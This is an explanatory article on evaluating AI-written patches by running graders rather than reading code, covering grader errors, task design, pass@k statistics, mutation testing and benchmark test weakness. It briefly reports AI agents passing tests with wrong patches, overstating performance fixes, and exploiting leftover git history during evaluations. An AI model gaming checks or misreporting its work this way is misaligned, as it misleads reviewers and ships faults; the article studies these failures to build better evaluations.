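# Evaluation in place of debugging for AI-written software: how evaluators are built and where they mislead

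## Why teams judge results instead of reading code

Evaluating AI-written software means deciding whether code works by running it against stated criteria, or by having another program or model score it, without necessarily reading the code. The practice has developed around coding agents, which are AI systems that take a request in ordinary language, search a codebase, edit files, run commands and return a finished change. Developers submit the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared codebase. Normally a colleague then reads the pull request and approves it, comments on it or sends it back, a step called code review. Agents now produce pull requests faster than colleagues can read them, so teams have begun to rely partly on automated evaluation. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) mentions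 one company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review.

### What becomes of debugging

Suppose users report that a website lets people log in with an empty password. A developer who debugs this by hand first reproduces the fault by leaving the password field blank and logging in. She then reads code, prints intermediate values and steps through the program until she finds the line that skips the password check when the field is empty. She changes that line, then retests by trying the blank password again and running the project's test suite (its stored collection of automatic checks) in case the change broke something else.

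A coding agent takes over the two middle steps of debugging. It searches for the faulty line and rewrites it, usually running its own tests along the way. The first and last steps become evaluation. To reproduce the fault, the team writes a check that fails on the current code and will pass once the fault is gone. To retest, the team runs that check and the older ones on the agent's revised code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from GitHub issues in popular Python projects, works the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes the benchmark only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones.

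Teams lose some knowledge when they judge results instead of reading code. A developer who traces a fault in the login page by hand learns why it happened, and may notice that the password-reset page has the same flaw. A check on the login page shows only that the symptom is gone under the conditions someone thought to specify.

### The vocabulary, on one small example

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a login fault of this kind to illustrate its terms. A *task* is one problem with defined inputs and success criteria. In this example, the inputs are the codebase containing the fault and the instruction to fix it, and the criterion is that the server must refuse both an empty password and a missing one. A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at the task. Evaluators usually run several trials because a model's output varies between attempts.

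The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The *outcome* is the state of the software when the trial ends. The outcome may differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. If the agent's last message says the login is fixed but the server still accepts a blank password, the outcome is a broken login.

A *grader* is the program, model or person that scores the trial. Anthropic's login task has more graders than usual. Tests submit an empty and a null password. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, look for type errors and security holes. Another grader checks the security log for a blocked attempt, and a language model scores the quality of the code against written criteria. Anthropic says that in practice teams mostly rely on unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) for correctness and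 a model for overall quality. An *evaluation* is the task together with its scoring logic.

The word *harness* refers to two pieces of software. The evaluation harness sets up the environment, gives the agent its instructions, runs and records the trials, and applies the graders. The agent harness, or scaffold, is a program such as Claude Code that lets the model act by passing it inputs and carrying out its tool calls. A score therefore measures the model and the agent harness together, and changing either can change the score.

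### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A *patch* is a proposed change to a codebase. A patch is either correct or wrong, and a grader either passes or fails it, so there are four cases.

| | Grader passes the patch | Grader fails the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | Correct accept | False reject |
| Patch is wrong | False accept | Correct reject |

Both errors can easily occur in the login example. If the suite tests only the empty password, a patch that rejects an empty string but still admits a request with no password will pass, which is a *false accept*. If the log check requires an event named "auth_blocked" but the instruction didn't give that name, a correct patch that logs "login_denied" will fail, which is a *false reject*. A false reject wastes work and may lead the agent to change correct code, but it leaves a failure that someone can investigate, whereas a false accept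 shows up as a pass.

The share of a grader's accepted patches that are faulty depends partly on the patches it receives. Suppose a hypothetical grader passes 95% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones. If it receives 100 patches, 80 of them correct, it passes 76 good ones and 5 bad ones, so about 6% of what it accepts is faulty. If the same grader receives 100 patches for harder problems, where the agent gets only 40 right, it passes 38 good ones and 15 bad ones, and the faulty share rises to 28%. Any published false-accept rate therefore needs a stated denominator, either all wrong patches or all accepted patches.

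The table is also difficult to use in practice because its rows assume somebody knows which patches are correct. The grader's own verdict can't establish that, so it takes stronger tests or careful human review.

### Scoring an agent and accepting a patch

People use the word "evaluation" for two jobs that need keeping apart.

In one kind of evaluation, a team keeps a bank of tasks, runs its agent on all of them and computes a pass rate. The team doesn't ship the code from these trials. The pass rate helps it choose between models, test new instructions or notice that an update has made things worse. Anthropic separates capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100%, so that a drop is a warning. Each task ideally comes with a *reference solution*, a known correct answer that shows the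 task can be solved and its graders work correctly.

In the other job, someone has to decide whether to accept an agent's patch for a live product. There is one patch and normally no reference solution, and the agent may have written some of the tests itself.

Grader errors have different effects when a team is comparing agents and when it is deciding whether to merge a patch. On a bank of tasks, a few false accepts inflate the pass rate, but a comparison between two agents can still be valid if the errors affect both about equally. At the point of merging, each false accept puts a fault in the product. A good score on the bank also doesn't show that a particular patch is correct. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Conversely, a team may have an excellent check for patches and still not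 know whether this month's model is better than last month's. People probably confuse the two purposes because the same test file can serve both.

### Reading as the bottleneck

Anthropic's guide mostly concerns the scoring of agents. The pressure on reading comes from the other job, deciding what to merge.

In November 2026 LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI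 code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the finding that review capacity is a bottleneck.

Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. This last group is already judging results by hand.

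*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a mid-sized software company's internal records, which are better evidence of how people review code than opinion surveys. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released during this period. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 baseline of 21.2. AI adoption accounts for only part of that increase; the main within-developer estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold rise. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

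The company coped mainly by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often on the pull requests they did review. The share of all pull requests with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half.

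The change in quality is harder to determine. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not grow as a share of the total, and developers were not disproportionately busy with bug fixes after merging AI-written work. He and colleagues caution that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval has become lenient or automatic, and that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out slow damage, and they come from one company with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories.

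In a much larger data set, reviewers responded differently to the same pressure. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper, not yet peer-reviewed, in which the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed the activity of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose 35.7%, but resolved issues, a rough count of finished work, rose only 13.7%. The time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. Comments per change rose 38.6%, so reviewers at these firms were reading more closely. Bug reports did not change significantly.

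The two findings conflict less than they seem to. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, and they drew slightly more human comments. In both data sets, people who still read the code do so slowly, but the firms differ in how much they merge unread. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics, as all 655 do, are more disciplined than most.

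There are signs that people are reviewing code less closely elsewhere, too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, with or without traces of AI. AI-written pull requests were also a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific submitters may account for it.

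Adding an AI reviewer may not shorten the review queue. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because the most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use AI for review.

### The case for the shift, and the doubt

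The best argument for judging results is that running a patch shows what it does, while reading it only gives the reader an opinion about what it will do. Once a team has turned a reported failure into a test, every later patch has to pass it, and running it takes almost no effort. A reviewer has to read each new patch afresh, and often nobody reads it carefully, to judge by the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company. Danjou, in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, says that the test suite is now the first reviewer, and that a team afraid to rely on its tests to merge trivial changes has a testing problem. (He works at Mergify, which sells merge automation; its own engineers went from 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026.) Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, wants authors to attach evidence that a change works, so that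 human reviewers can focus on risk, intent and accountability. Much of this has already happened, since 71% of the developers who answered that question for Newman and colleagues said their reviewing had moved toward design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

But a grader checks only what somebody thought to specify, and good reviewers are useful partly because they notice what nobody specified. Danjou concedes that no AI reviewer will tell a team that a flawless piece of restructuring is wasted because the feature is about to be removed. When METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers to judge patches, they would have rejected many that had passed automated tests. Reading code also keeps people able to review it. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a team that stops reading gradually loses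 the ability to start again. Woodruff infers that the slow review queue is a working safeguard, with reviewers stopping bad code before it leads to bug reports, though the figures he cites don't count what reviewers stopped. Still, his inference makes steady revert rates less reassuring, and those rates would rise late, if at all, when code works today but nobody understands it. Anthropic itself warns that automated evaluations can create false confidence when they do not match real use. Most teams would struggle to notice, because only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said that their organisations track the defects that escape into production.

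## Writing the tasks and the pass criteria

A grader checks only what someone thought to specify, so a team must first decide what to specify. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes the common mistake of writing the scoring criteria before looking at any data. A team that does this tests for the failures it can imagine, while its agent may be failing in other ways. Teams do better to start with failures that have already happened.

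### Collecting failures and sorting them by cause

Anthropic advises teams to start with what they already check by hand before a release, then go through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that hurt users most. Teams that use coding agents can also look at sources such as patches that reviewers sent back and merged changes that somebody later reverted.

*Error analysis* means reading these records and sorting the failures by cause. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a process in which a reviewer who knows the product reads each transcript and writes a free-form note on what went wrong. The note usually covers only the first error, because early errors tend to cause later ones. The reviewer then groups similar notes into categories, counts the failures in each, and stops reading when new transcripts no longer add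 or change a category.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), the same two writers recommend at least 100 varied transcripts, with a person annotating the first 30 unaided. After that, an agent can search the rest for similar cases while the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Earlier suggestions from the agent can bias the person. These numbers are rules of thumb from consulting and teaching, and nobody seems to have tested them experimentally.

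Sorting failures by cause gives different groups from sorting them by symptom. Suppose a team finds 30 failures in its transcripts, with symptoms spread over the login page, the export function and the calendar. Sorting by cause shows that in 14 of them the agent fixed the exact input named in the bug report and ignored similar inputs. An agent could easily make the same mistake when fixing the login that accepts an empty password, so a task built from that bug should also test a request with no password at all.

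### The login task, written badly and then well

Suppose the team copies the bug report into the task as the agent's instruction:

> Users can log in without a password. Fix it.

The team writes three tests. The first sends a login request with an empty password, and the second sends one with no password field. Both pass only if the server replies with status code 401, the standard web code for missing or invalid credentials. The third test checks the security log for an event named "auth_blocked".

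The agent writes a patch that rejects both requests with status code 400, which means a malformed request, and logs each one as "login_refused". Nobody can log in without a password any more, yet the patch fails all three tests. These are false rejects, because the instruction mentioned neither code 401 nor the event's name. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. (It found a similar fault in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, where tests assumed a file path that the task hadn't given.)

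A better version reads:

> The login page accepts an empty password. Change the server so that a login request with an empty password, or with no password field, receives status 401 and does not start a session. Record each refusal in the security log as an event of type "auth_blocked". Users with a valid password, including one made up only of spaces, must still be able to log in.

This version says what the result must be and leaves the method to the agent. Anthropic warns against grading the specific steps an agent took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. Its own illustration of the login task breaks this advice, since it requires the agent to use a particular file-reading tool on the authentication folder. An agent that read the same files with a shell command would presumably fail that check however good its patch was. (Anthropic does say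 that the example is meant to display every type of grader.)

The pass criteria should also lead two experts in the field, working separately, to the same verdict on a solution, which Anthropic proposes as the mark of a good task. The first version of the login task doesn't meet this standard. One engineer might accept the patch that returns code 400 because it closes the hole, while another might reject it because other programs rely on code 401.

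It's worth checking agreement on a few real patches, because people agree less than they expect to. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, reports that agreement between human raters is often as low as 0.2 to 0.3 on Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two reviewers each pass 70% of patches at random, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 68% of patches, kappa is only 0.24. A criterion like "returns status 401" should do much better than that, but one like "the code is easy to maintain" may not.

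### Reference solution, opposite cases and a clean start

Before using the task, its author runs the graders on a reference solution, which should pass, and on the original faulty code, which should fail.

A reference solution won't reveal a hidden requirement, though. Its author knows that the tests expect code 401 and will write 401 even if the instruction never mentions it. A colleague who hasn't seen the tests can expose the gap by trying to solve the task from the instruction alone. Agent runs can expose it too. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails all of many trials, the task is usually broken.

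The graders also need cases where the behaviour should not occur. A patch that makes the server refuse everybody passes all three original tests, as long as it logs the refusals. The team therefore adds a test that logs in with a valid password. It adds another for the password made of spaces, because an agent might strip the spaces before checking for an empty field and lock that user out.

The same applies to the whole collection of tasks. When Anthropic built evaluations for web search in Claude's chat product, it included both questions that needed a search and questions the model should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. A coding team might include a bug report about a login that the server was right to refuse. The agent should explain this and leave the code unchanged.

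Finally, every trial has to start from a clean environment. If the security log survives from one trial to the next, the log test will find an old "auth_blocked" event and pass a patch that logs nothing. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by previous trials. Shared resource limits can instead lower scores. If ten trials crash because the machine runs out of memory, those crashes reflect one machine failure and provide little evidence about the agent.

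The agent in the evaluation should also work much like the one that developers use. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open-weight model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and about 35% with the other.

### Moving a task from the capability suite to the regression suite

A suite is a collection of tasks. If the agent solves the login task in three trials out of ten, the task belongs in the capability suite. Once the agent passes it almost every time, the task can "graduate", as Anthropic puts it, to the regression suite, which the team runs continuously.

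Anthropic gives no threshold for graduation, and a short run of passes can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would pass ten trials in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a true rate below 90% with 95% confidence takes about 30 straight passes.

Regression suites also produce false alarms. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent passes each one 98% of the time, at least one task will fail in about 64% of runs, even if the agent hasn't changed. It makes sense to repeat a failed task several times before looking for a cause.

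As tasks graduate from the capability suite, the team has to add harder ones, or the suite will stop showing improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-attempt coding evaluations didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo built a new evaluation in response.

Once the team merges the fix, it adds the login tests to the product's test suite. The agent's regression suite is separate. The regression task gives the agent the old, faulty codebase again and checks that it can still make the repair.

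### Counting repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

Because an agent's results vary between trials, one success rate can describe quite different behaviour. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For one task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

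At a 75% success rate, pass^3 is the 42% that Anthropic calculated, while pass@3 is about 98%.

pass^k suits an agent that people expect to work every time they use it. pass@k suits a team that can generate several patches and keep a correct one, but this only works if the team can tell which one is correct. Suppose a grader passes 25% of wrong patches and makes its errors independently. If the agent submits three wrong patches, at least one will get through 58% of the time.

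To estimate both measures, Bjarnason and colleagues run each task $m$ times and count the successes, $c$. They then work out what share of the possible groups of $k$ trials contains at least one success, and what share contains nothing else:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 trials on a task, there are 120 ways to pick three of those trials. All three are successes in 35 of these picks, so pass^3 is 29%. All three are failures in only one, so pass@3 is 99%. A suite's score on each measure is the average over its tasks.

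Averaging success rates across tasks before applying the power gives the wrong result. Devstral-2's average success rate of 63.5% would give a pass^5 of about 10% (0.635⁵), but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 49.1%. Its pass@5 was 76.2%, while the same method gives over 99%. The model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repetition changes the result less than the average would imply. Anthropic's figure of 42% likewise holds only if the agent has a 75% chance on every task. If it always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 50% of the time, the average is still 75%, but pass^3 is 56%.

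The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it on every run can still be large. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold. The agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times.

### How many tasks are enough

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by Anthropic's Miller, suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The two recommendations are compatible because the smaller set is meant to detect much larger changes.

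A score on a suite estimates how the agent would do on all tasks of that sort. If the agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, with one trial each, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For 40 tasks and a score of 80%, the margin is 12.4 percentage points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%.

Even this range is only approximate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in simulations that the usual formula gives unreliable and generally too narrow margins below a few hundred tasks. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If the agent solves all 40 tasks, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. For 32 successes in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 90%.

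Comparing two versions of an agent takes more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. When each version gets its own set of tasks, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks per version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it's real (80% power). The formula gives these results:

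| True change in success rate | Independent tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 80% | about 12 |
| 30% to 70% | about 21 |
| 50% to 80% | about 36 |
| 80% to 90% | about 200 |
| 80% to 85% | about 900 |

With 20 to 50 tasks, a team can detect changes of 30 or 40 percentage points, which do happen early in a project. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic says it began with about 20 queries, when rewording an instruction might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. Once an agent succeeds 80% of the time, most remaining improvements will be much smaller, and a team with 40 tasks will usually miss them.

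Running both versions on the same tasks lowers the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks on which they disagree contribute to the difference between their scores. Suppose the new version solves 10% of tasks that the old one failed, and fails 5% that the old one solved. Detecting this 5-point gain takes about 460 shared tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, on shared tasks, the standard error of the difference is typically about the same as the standard error of one score. That roughly halves the number of tasks needed, to between 450 and 500 in this example.

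McNemar's test, one of several in Chandrahas's (2026) *evalci* software library, uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If a new version fixes four tasks out of 40 and breaks two, its score rises by 5 percentage points, but two equally good versions that differed on six tasks would split them at least that unevenly 69% of the time. The smallest gain that passes the usual 5% threshold is six tasks fixed and none broken. A team that tries ten new prompts and keeps the best one needs a stricter threshold, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm.

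**Repeating trials.** Miller explains that several answers to one question aren't independent draws, so the correct method is to average each task's trials first and calculate the standard error from those averages. Suppose a team runs 40 tasks ten times each, and the agent always solves the same 32 tasks and always fails the other 8. The repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks, so the margin is still about 12 points. If the team put 400 results into the margin formula instead of 40, it would get 3.9 points, which is too small.

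Repeats reduce the noise that comes from the agent's own variability. In one of Miller's examples, running 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By Miller's formula, using the same number of trials to run 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2 points.

This variability is large enough to mislead people who rely on single runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in the model's output) to zero didn't remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain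 about 36. Those numbers match a calculation that counts only the variation between runs, so a team can use them to plan a test of whether a version is better on those 500 tasks, but not of whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

Similar tasks measure performance less precisely than the same number of unrelated ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used public results from 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified to simulate small evaluations. When Qiu drew 40 tasks at random, a typical submission's score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When all 40 came from two codebases, it rose to 9.0, making them about as precise as 26 random tasks. Near-copies reduce precision much more. On a set of school maths problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points for 100 problems made by varying 10 templates, against 2.7 for 100 problems from separate templates.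 A team that writes ten versions of the login task, with a different page or field name in each, should therefore count them as little more than one task.

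## Building graders that run the code

Once a task specifies the required result, each requirement must be turned into a check that a computer can perform. An executable grader performs these checks by running the patched software or analysing its code automatically. Anthropic says the strengths of such graders include speed, low cost and reproducible verdicts. Their weaknesses include brittleness, because they can fail a valid solution that doesn't match the expected pattern. A pass is stronger evidence from some kinds of grader than from others.

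### Three tests and a wrong patch

Suppose the server's login code looks like this:

```python
def login(request):
    user = find_user(request["username"])
    password = request.get("password")
    if password and not matches(password, user):
        return refuse(401)
    return start_session(user)
```

The words `password and` are the fault. When the password is empty or missing, the server skips the comparison and starts a session. The team starts with three of the tests from the improved task, all using the account of a user named Ana:

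1. A request with an empty password gets status 401 and no session.
2. A request with no password field gets status 401 and no session.
3. A request with Ana's own password starts a session.

Tests 1 and 2 fail on this code and must pass after a fix, so benchmarks call them *fail-to-pass* tests. Test 3 already passes and must keep passing, so it is a *pass-to-pass* test. If all three pass, the patch has changed the reported behaviour on two inputs and preserved the old behaviour on one.

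An agent then replaces the last three lines with these:

```python
    if not password:
        return refuse(401)
    return start_session(user)
```

All three tests pass, but the agent has removed the comparison instead of adding to it, so any non-empty password now opens any account. This is a *plausible-but-wrong patch*, one that passes the available tests but fails stronger ones.

Most real projects would have an older test that tries a wrong password, so it makes sense to run the whole suite and not just the tests nearest the change. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 of the patches (about 8%) were wrong.

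### Properties instead of examples

A property-based test states a rule and generates inputs that might break it. For the login, the rule has two halves:

- A session starts only if the submitted password is the account's own.
- The account's own password always starts a session.

The testing tool generates random accounts and passwords and reports any combination that breaks the rule. The agent's patch breaks the first half of the rule almost immediately, on the first generated password that isn't the account's own. The second half catches a server that refuses everybody and, if the tool generates passwords made only of spaces, a patch that treats them as empty.

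A pass means the tool found no violation among the inputs it tried, perhaps a few hundred. The code may still break the rule on inputs that the generator rarely produces. The rule itself can also be wrong. If the server deliberately locks an account after five failed attempts, the second half of the rule is false, and the test will reject correct code.

### Comparing with an older version

Sometimes an earlier version of the program can supply the expected result, so nobody needs to write it down. The grader runs both versions on the same inputs and reports any difference, a method called *differential testing*. It works well for patches that shouldn't change behaviour, such as those that reorganise code or make it faster.

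Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and public projects had merged. They generated tests for the changed code and compared its outputs with those of the old code. The outputs differed for 24 fixes. In 10 the difference was intended or harmless, but the other 14 changed what the software did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One replaced a linear search with a binary search that missed a key if users had inserted the keys in descending order. The tests that came with the fixes didn't include any of the affected inputs.

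The old version is a poorer guide for a bug fix, because it is wrong on the inputs the fix should correct. Tests that copy their expected results from faulty code can make the faulty behavior a requirement, as Wu and colleagues note. Benchmarks therefore often compare a patch with the official fix, but a patch can differ from it without being wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260 of its 877 patches as differing from the official fix. Its researchers inspected 77 of those by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

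### Final state and static analysis

A server can reply with status 401 and still create a session, for instance if the code starts the session before checking the password. A test that checks only the reply would pass this code. A state check examines the state left after the run, so it would query the session table and find a session for the rejected user. Passing a state check shows that the expected record exists, but not that the right event produced it. For example, a patch that writes "auth_blocked" to the security log on every login, including successful ones, would pass a check that only looks for that entry.

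Static analysis covers lines that no test runs. If the code declares its types accurately, a type checker can establish that it never passes a missing password to a function that accepts only text. Other tools look for known insecure patterns. None of these tools checks who should be able to log in. The patch that accepts any password is tidy and consistently typed, so it would probably pass them all.

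### A new test must fail on the unfixed code

Tests can be wrong, so a task's author also runs them on the faulty code. Suppose Test 1 misspells Ana's username, and the server returns 401 for unknown users. The test then passes both before and after the fix, without checking how the server handles empty passwords. Running it on the old code exposes the mistake, because it should fail there. It also helps to read the failure message, because a test that fails on the old code only because a library is missing hasn't reproduced the bug.

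Qi and colleagues' study shows what can happen without this check. All 30 merged fixes were presented as performance improvements, and all changed at least one test. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17 of those. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

A fix to the build tool Rsbuild shows how a performance test can be useless. GitHub's Copilot agent added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, more than 2,000 times faster than the limit, so it would have passed too. A fix to the scheduling software Cal.com came with a more useful test. The agent Devin reported cutting a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and the test set a limit of 2 seconds. That would catch a return to the old code, but not a later change that slowed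 the calculation to just under 2 seconds.

A test of ordinary behaviour should pass both before and after a performance fix, since the fix isn't meant to change the results, so it can't show that the code became faster. Qi and colleagues measured 30 performance fixes by agents and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. They picked fixes that changed a test and were feasible to rerun, so these proportions may not hold for agents' performance fixes in general.

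A test should at least fail on the old code, but one that does so and passes on a particular fix can easily still accept bad fixes or reject good ones. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that tries generated tests on large pools of patches. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix for 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9.21% of tasks. This second standard is severe, because a single misjudged patch fails the whole task, but the gap is still large.

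The risk grows when the agent writes both the patch and the tests, because one misreading of the issue can affect both. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 50 of 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) passed generated tests but failed the benchmark's evaluation, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33%). Both models are old, so the rates may have changed. The experiment detected these failures only because it used held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works.

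### Mutation testing

To find out what a suite would miss, a team can plant faults in correct code and count how many the tests catch. This is *mutation testing*, and each altered copy of the code is a *mutant*. The starting point here is a correct fix for the login:

```python
    if not password or not matches(password, user):
        return refuse(401)
    return start_session(user)
```

Here `refuse` also writes the "auth_blocked" event to the security log. The team makes seven mutants and runs the three original tests on each.

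| Planted change | Caught by |
|---|---|
| Restore the original fault | Tests 1 and 2 |
| Reply with status 400 instead of 401 | Tests 1 and 2 |
| Refuse everybody | Test 3 |
| Remove the password comparison | nothing |
| Treat a password of spaces as empty | nothing |
| Stop writing to the security log | nothing |
| Write `not password` as `password in (None, "")` | nothing |

The last mutant behaves the same as the correct code whenever the password is text or missing, so no fair test could catch it. Such a mutant is *equivalent*, and the team leaves it out of the score:

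$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{mutants planted} - \text{equivalent mutants}} = \frac{3}{7-1} = 50\%$$

The team can use the surviving mutants to decide which checks to add. The two-part password rule catches two of them and raises the score to 5 out of 6, or 83%. A check of the security log catches the last one. A score of 100% would still mean only that the grader catches the faults somebody planted.

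Coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, is a weaker measure. Tests 1 and 2 run the line that refuses the request, and the refusal writes to the log, but neither test checks the log. The logging code counts as covered even though the tests would still pass if the logging stopped.

### How weak ordinary suites are

SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the pull requests that originally fixed each issue. Developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes AI agents would make years later. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and reran the patches of the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's leaderboard as of December 2025. Of 11,041 patches that had passed, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. The leading agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell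 to fifth place.

That is a share of all accepted patches, so it doesn't show what share of wrong patches the original tests catch.

Yu and colleagues made the new tests with GPT-5 in two stages. In the first, the model reads the issue, the official fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then checks whether its tests depend on details specific to the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens those that do. Next, a program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that the suite doesn't yet run.

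The second stage uses more elaborate mutants than those in the login table. The model writes patches that are subtly wrong yet still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the official fix. The model adds a test to catch any wrong mutant that passes the strengthened suite, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

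Simply asking for more tests accounted for most of the drop in the agents' scores, lowering them by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Covering the missed lines increased the drop to only 11.3 points, while using the mutants raised it to 14.6. Running a line apparently adds little if the test doesn't check the right thing about the result.

Harder tasks can have weak tests too. The best agent had solved only 45.89% of SWE-bench Pro, yet the same method lowered scores on 150 of its tasks by an average of 16.5 points.

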